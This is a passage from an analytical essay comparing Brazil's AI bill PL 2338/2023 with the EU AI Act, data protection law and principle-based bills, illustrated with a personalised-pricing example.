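Bioni maintains that rights and innovation belong together, but the Chamber invited a different mix of speakers to discuss each. Participation in its hearings was broad overall but narrow on particular subjects. According to Rodrigues and colleagues, civil society provided 28.6% of the speakers at the July 2025 hearing on fundamental rights. It provided none at the August hearing on the national AI industry and its competitiveness, where two-thirds of the speakers came from the private sector, and none at the two hearings on infrastructure and support for innovation.

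### The choice is between kinds of innovation

Bioni and colleagues argue that a country need not choose between innovation and fundamental rights. They say the real choice is between innovation that strengthens the democratic rule of law and innovation that weakens it. This is also Bioni's own view, since he had already rejected "false trade-offs" when the bill was introduced.

Their main historical example is the 2008 financial crisis. They argue that the industry had captured its regulators, especially the enforcement of the rules, and that the collapse that followed held back social, economic and technological development for years. The example shows that weak supervision can be very expensive, but not that any particular duty in an AI law is worth its cost. They also expect impact assessments to help companies by catching problems early and earning public trust. This is plausible, but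 they give no figures for either effect.

The Centre for Information Policy Leadership (CIPL), a think tank with industry backing, raised the problems of cost and rigidity in its January 2024 comments on the bill. Bioni's design deals with rigidity fairly well. The authority can update the list of high-risk uses, and companies can try out new systems under a regulator's supervision in regulatory sandboxes.

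Scaling duties to risk only partly answers the concern about cost. It spares most companies the heaviest duties, but a right that applies at every tier costs something at every tier, even for a shop that rents a chatbot. Such rights are the most reliable protection in the design, and scaling cannot make them cheaper. It would be more accurate to say that some protections are worth their cost than to say that no trade-off exists.

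Data Privacy Brasil argues that some duties would save companies money. It wants to make the preliminary assessment compulsory again, partly because a company would then know early whether it needed a full impact assessment. It also wants the law to set a minimum method, so that companies acting in good faith would not face penalties for guessing wrong. Without that minimum, each sector would have to wait for its own regulator, and some companies would face enforcement much sooner than others.

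A clear method would probably help companies that need a full assessment, but a compulsory check is just extra work for a company with a harmless product. The Senate text allows regulators to waive the check, while the submission would only allow them to simplify it.

Restrictions on harmful AI systems will not by themselves produce better kinds of innovation. Bioni and colleagues recognise this when they ask for a chapter on public programmes. They suggest that the state should encourage diverse, open databases and AI systems made in Brazil, and train people to develop and use them.

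Data Privacy Brasil's submission develops part of the idea by proposing rules for sharing data between public bodies, companies and civil society, including shared data pools in fields such as health and education. These proposals support the claim about innovation better than another duty on companies would, but they would need public money and institutions to run them.

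## How the design differs from the EU AI Act and from laws of principle

PL 2338/2023 closely resembles the EU AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024. Both ban some uses of AI, put heavy duties on a list of high-risk uses, and lighter duties or none on the rest. Park (2023), in *Bridging the Global Divide in AI Regulation*, describes Brazil's bill as modelled on the Act. Mendes and Kira (2023), in *The road to regulation of artificial intelligence*, accept the resemblance but deny that Brazil merely copied the Act, because its bill also gives rights to the people AI affects. Mendes was defending her own work, since she was the rapporteur of the commission that drafted the bill.

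The contrast was sharper in 2023 than it is now. The EU added some individual rights before it adopted its law, and Brazil's Senate cut back several of the rights in the bill.

### What the two texts share

The 2023 text and the EU Act both ban AI that manipulates people into harming themselves or exploits vulnerable groups. Both also ban social scoring by public bodies, and the EU Act extends this ban to companies. The EU Act's list of bans is longer and includes inferring emotions at work or school and building face databases by scraping images indiscriminately.

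*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amends the AI Act, added bans on AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of people without their consent. The bans, which apply from 2 December 2026, cover tools intended to produce such material and tools that foreseeably produce it and lack reasonable safeguards. Brazilian campaigners have criticised the Senate text for relying only on a tool's purpose, a problem the European wording avoids.

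The EU AI Act has two groups of high-risk uses. The first is safety components in products that the EU already regulates, such as lifts and medical devices. The second, listed in Annex III, covers eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes. Essential services include credit scoring, which the Senate removed from Brazil's list.

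A European company can take an Annex III system out of the high-risk tier if it judges, and documents, that the system poses no significant risk. Gasiola, Cen and Zufall (2026), in *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act*, warn that letting companies choose how to measure risk invites "risk hacking", in which they place their systems in too low a risk tier. The Senate text is more vulnerable to this because it makes the preliminary assessment voluntary.

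Below the high-risk tier, the EU Act imposes little beyond some transparency duties and encourages companies to adopt voluntary codes of conduct. The 2023 text, by contrast, put general duties on every provider and operator.

### What an individual can claim under the EU Act

The 2023 text sets out people's rights before the risk tiers, while the EU Act starts with companies' duties. Much of the Act follows European product safety law, under which a manufacturer must meet requirements before selling a product and a market surveillance authority checks compliance. People benefit from these duties but usually cannot invoke them in their own case. For example, the Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, but someone rejected by such a system cannot use that duty to demand that a human reconsider the decision.

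The Act does give individuals three kinds of protection of their own:

- **Notice.** Under Article 50, providers must design systems that deal directly with people so that those people know they are dealing with AI, unless it is obvious. Under Article 26, organisations that use an Annex III system to make decisions about people, or to help make them, must tell those people. Employers must also tell workers before using a high-risk system in the workplace.
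- **Complaint.** Article 85 lets anyone who believes that someone has broken the Act complain to a market surveillance authority. The authority must take the complaint into account in its work, but Article 85 does not entitle the person to a ruling on their own case.
- **Explanation.** Article 86 covers decisions based on the output of most Annex III systems. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The person can then obtain "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI's role and the main elements of the decision, in the wording reproduced in RGPD's *Right to explanation of individual decision-making*.

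The AI Act's right to an explanation does not cover safety systems for infrastructure such as roads and water supply, and it does not apply where other EU law already provides an explanation, as the law firm Steptoe notes. BEUC (2026), a federation of European consumer groups that campaigned for Article 86, argues that explanations must let consumers challenge decisions effectively. But the Act gives consumers no right to contest a decision or have a person review it. The 2023 text gives both rights and lets people enforce them individually or collectively, before regulators or in court. The two laws differ less on collective enforcement, since consumer organisations can bring representative actions over breaches of the AI Act.

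Article 27 also requires some organisations to assess a high-risk system's effects on fundamental rights before using it. This applies to public bodies, private providers of public services, and companies that use AI to assess creditworthiness or price life and health insurance. They must describe who could be harmed, how, and what they will do if it happens, then report the results to the authority. The 2023 text goes further by requiring an impact assessment for every high-risk system and making the conclusions public.

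### What changed after the *Key Themes* comparison

Bioni and colleagues had only drafts of the EU Act to compare with Brazil's bill, and two parts of their comparison are now out of date. The European Commission's original proposal contained no right to explanation, as an essay from the research programme AlgoSoc points out, but the final Act includes one.

The EU AI Act as adopted provides for less public participation than the proposal the paper assessed. The paper rated that proposal "high" for democratic oversight, partly because the European Parliament's version required organisations to involve representatives of affected people when assessing a high-risk system's impact. Article 27 of the adopted Act covers fewer organisations and contains no such duty, so the high rating no longer seems justified.

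In July 2026 the EU postponed the main high-risk rules for Annex III systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products from August 2027 to August 2028. Technical standards and national systems for checking compliance were late, which made the rules more burdensome than legislators had expected. The delay also covers the Article 26 notices and the Article 27 assessments.

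The amendment left the Act's general application date of 2 August 2026 in place for Articles 50, 85 and 86, according to a timeline by the think tank FPF (2026). Article 86, which contains the right to explanation, already applies, but it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that classify systems as high-risk do not apply until December 2027. It is doubtful that anyone can use the right before then.

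Even after that date, the Act will apply to older high-risk systems only if their design changes significantly, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. In 2028, a bank still using an unchanged scoring system from 2026 might therefore not have to give its customers an explanation under Article 86. The Senate text has a similar weakness, because any delay or dispute over its high-risk list would also affect the rights tied to that list.

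### What data protection law already provides

Europeans and Brazilians already have rights over automated decisions under data protection law, so new rights in an AI law may look redundant.

Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection regulation, generally forbids decisions based solely on automated processing if they have legal or similarly significant effects. There are exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and specific laws. Where a contract or consent allows such a decision, the person can still demand human intervention, give their point of view and contest the result. The EU's Court of Justice has interpreted these rights broadly. In 2023 it held that a credit agency's score can itself count as an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it. In 2025 it held that people can obtain an explanation of the procedure and principles actually used to reach a result about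 them.

Article 20 of Brazil's LGPD lets people request a review of decisions that affect their interests and are based solely on automated processing of their personal data, including decisions that profile them as consumers or borrowers. They can also ask for the criteria and procedures used, subject to trade secrets. The effect on their interests does not have to be significant, so this right is easier to invoke than the European one. But the review does not have to involve a human. The 2018 law required one, but the government removed that requirement, and President Jair Bolsonaro vetoed Congress's 2019 attempt to restore it.

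Both laws do not cover many decisions in which a person takes part. If a bank employee looks at a score and then refuses the loan, the bank can argue that the decision was not solely automated. Article 86 of the EU AI Act narrows this gap by covering human decisions based on an AI system's output.

The 2023 text adds more to the LGPD than Article 86 adds to the GDPR. It covers recommendations and predictions as well as final decisions, and does not require the process to be fully automated or to use personal data. The Senate text would limit most of this gain to high-risk systems. For a fully automated decision outside that tier, a Brazilian could request a review, but another machine might carry it out, while a European could insist on review by a person if the decision's effect was significant enough. The European would therefore have the stronger remedy in that situation, even though the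 Senate text has a chapter of rights and the EU Act does not.

### Laws that state principles

The version of PL 21/2020 that the Chamber approved had 16 articles, and only three mentioned risk. The word appeared in the definition of an impact report, the description of the principle of safety, and an instruction to those who develop or use AI to assess a system's objectives, benefits and risks before implementing it. The bill had no risk tiers and no list of rights, although Bismarck's original proposal had set out to establish rights as well as principles and duties.

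Bioni and colleagues found the same approach in three other bills. PL 5051/2019, from Senator Styvenson Valentim, and PL 759/2023, from Deputy Lebrão, never mention risk. PL 872/2021, from Senator Veneziano Vital do Rêgo, mentions it once, requiring AI to follow governance standards for managing and mitigating risks without explaining what that involves.

They object that such texts lack "normative density", meaning that they do not specify who must do what, or what happens if nobody does it. A principle of transparency might influence how a judge reads another law, but it does not specify whom a rejected applicant should ask for an explanation, how long the applicant must wait or what the answer should contain. The objection is slightly too strong for PL 21/2020, which makes assessing risks before implementation a duty. But the bill requires no particular method or record, so a regulator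 would struggle to prove that a company had neglected this duty.

The case for principles is reasonable, since they cost companies little, do not require legislators to predict which uses will prove dangerous, and can leave the details to regulators who know their own sectors. Park argues that AI's harms mostly resemble existing problems in each field, so rules should fit the use. He objects to making every high-risk system meet the same requirements on safety, fairness, accuracy and privacy, when a system may raise only some of those concerns. An autonomous vehicle mainly needs to be safe, while software that allocates jobs or loans needs to be fair and explainable.

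Park's argument supports sector rules better than PL 21/2020, because Park wants definite objectives for each type of AI and measurable international standards, and a list of principles supplies neither. PL 21/2020 would also have made it harder for regulators to fill the gaps. According to The Brazilian Report, it allowed further regulation only where absolutely necessary and after an impact assessment. This would have given companies flexibility but limited the regulators on whom the approach depends.

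Bioni and colleagues also want sector regulators to have a role. They argue that a general law gives those regulators a common foundation, and that sector rules alone are not enough because AI causes harm across the whole economy. The argument is strongest where no specialist regulator exists. An online furniture shop, for example, has no equivalent of a bank's regulator, which understands credit.

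The dispute continued after PL 2338/2023 reached the Senate. In December 2023, Senator Marcos Pontes proposed a replacement text that left out the chapters on rights and governance measures, as well as algorithmic impact assessments. Mendes and Kira called this a setback and described impact assessments as the foundation of any risk-based approach. Pontes's draft would have weakened both layers of the bill by removing people's listed rights and companies' main duty to study and reduce harm. The version the Senate approved a year later kept both.

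### A price-setting tool

Suppose an online shop uses software to set a price for each visitor, based on their postcode, device and past purchases. A customer in a poor district sees a washing machine for 2,200 reais, while a friend across the city sees it for 2,000. No employee approves either price. Retail pricing is not on Brazil's or the EU's high-risk list, although the EU's list includes pricing for life and health insurance.

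| Text | Duties on the shop or its supplier | What the customer can claim under that text |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2023 text | Assess and record the risk; meet general duties on transparency, data, bias and security | Advance information, an explanation and non-discrimination; contestation and human review if the effect is significant |
| Senate text | Keep the system secure and respect people's rights; risk assessment is voluntary | Notice of AI use, privacy and non-discrimination under a narrower definition |
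| EU AI Act | Probably none specific to pricing | Probably nothing |
| PL 21/2020 | Follow principles and consider risks before use | No listed right |

The customer gains most from the explanation under the 2023 text. According to Article 8 in AGORA's *Brazil Federal Senate Bill of Law No. 2338, of 2023* (2023), an English copy of the bill, the explanation covers the data used, their source, the criteria and, where appropriate, the weight of each. The customer could learn that the postcode raised the price. The bill's definition of discrimination includes socioeconomic class, so the shop might then have to justify charging more in poor districts. Higher delivery costs could be a legitimate reason, but a lack of competing shops nearby would be harder to defend.

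The customer's right to contest the price would be less certain, because a difference of 200 reais may not be "significant". But the right also covers decisions based on discriminatory or statistically unreliable inferences. The shop could fairly object that it might have to explain thousands of small price differences, and that competitors posing as customers could learn how it sets prices, because Article 8 does not expressly protect trade secrets.

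Other laws would also help the customer under any of the four texts. In Brazil, the LGPD would let the customer request a review and ask about the criteria, because the pricing is fully automated and uses personal data. In Europe, the price difference is probably too small for Article 22 of the GDPR to apply, but consumer law requires online sellers to tell customers when they have used automated decision-making to personalise a price. This is a point in favour of sector rules, since a narrow consumer rule gives the European customer a notice that the AI Act does not.

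Regulators can also punish unfair pricing under Brazil's existing consumer law. In 2018, the federal consumer protection department fined the travel site Decolar 7.5 million reais for offering customers different prices and availability based on their location. However, the complaint came from a competitor, Booking.com. Customers can rarely see the prices other people get, so they may never suspect unfair treatment. Advance information and a right to an explanation would help them discover such practices.

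A separate bill on consumer rights in AI could restore some of the protection that the Senate text removed, if Congress passes it. The Chamber's science and technology committee approved the bill in June 2026, according to TeleSíntese's *Comissão aprova PL sobre direitos do consumidor de IA* (2026). It includes transparency duties, human review of automated decisions and audits for discrimination. Tenants and workers might not regain protection, because the bill is about consumers.
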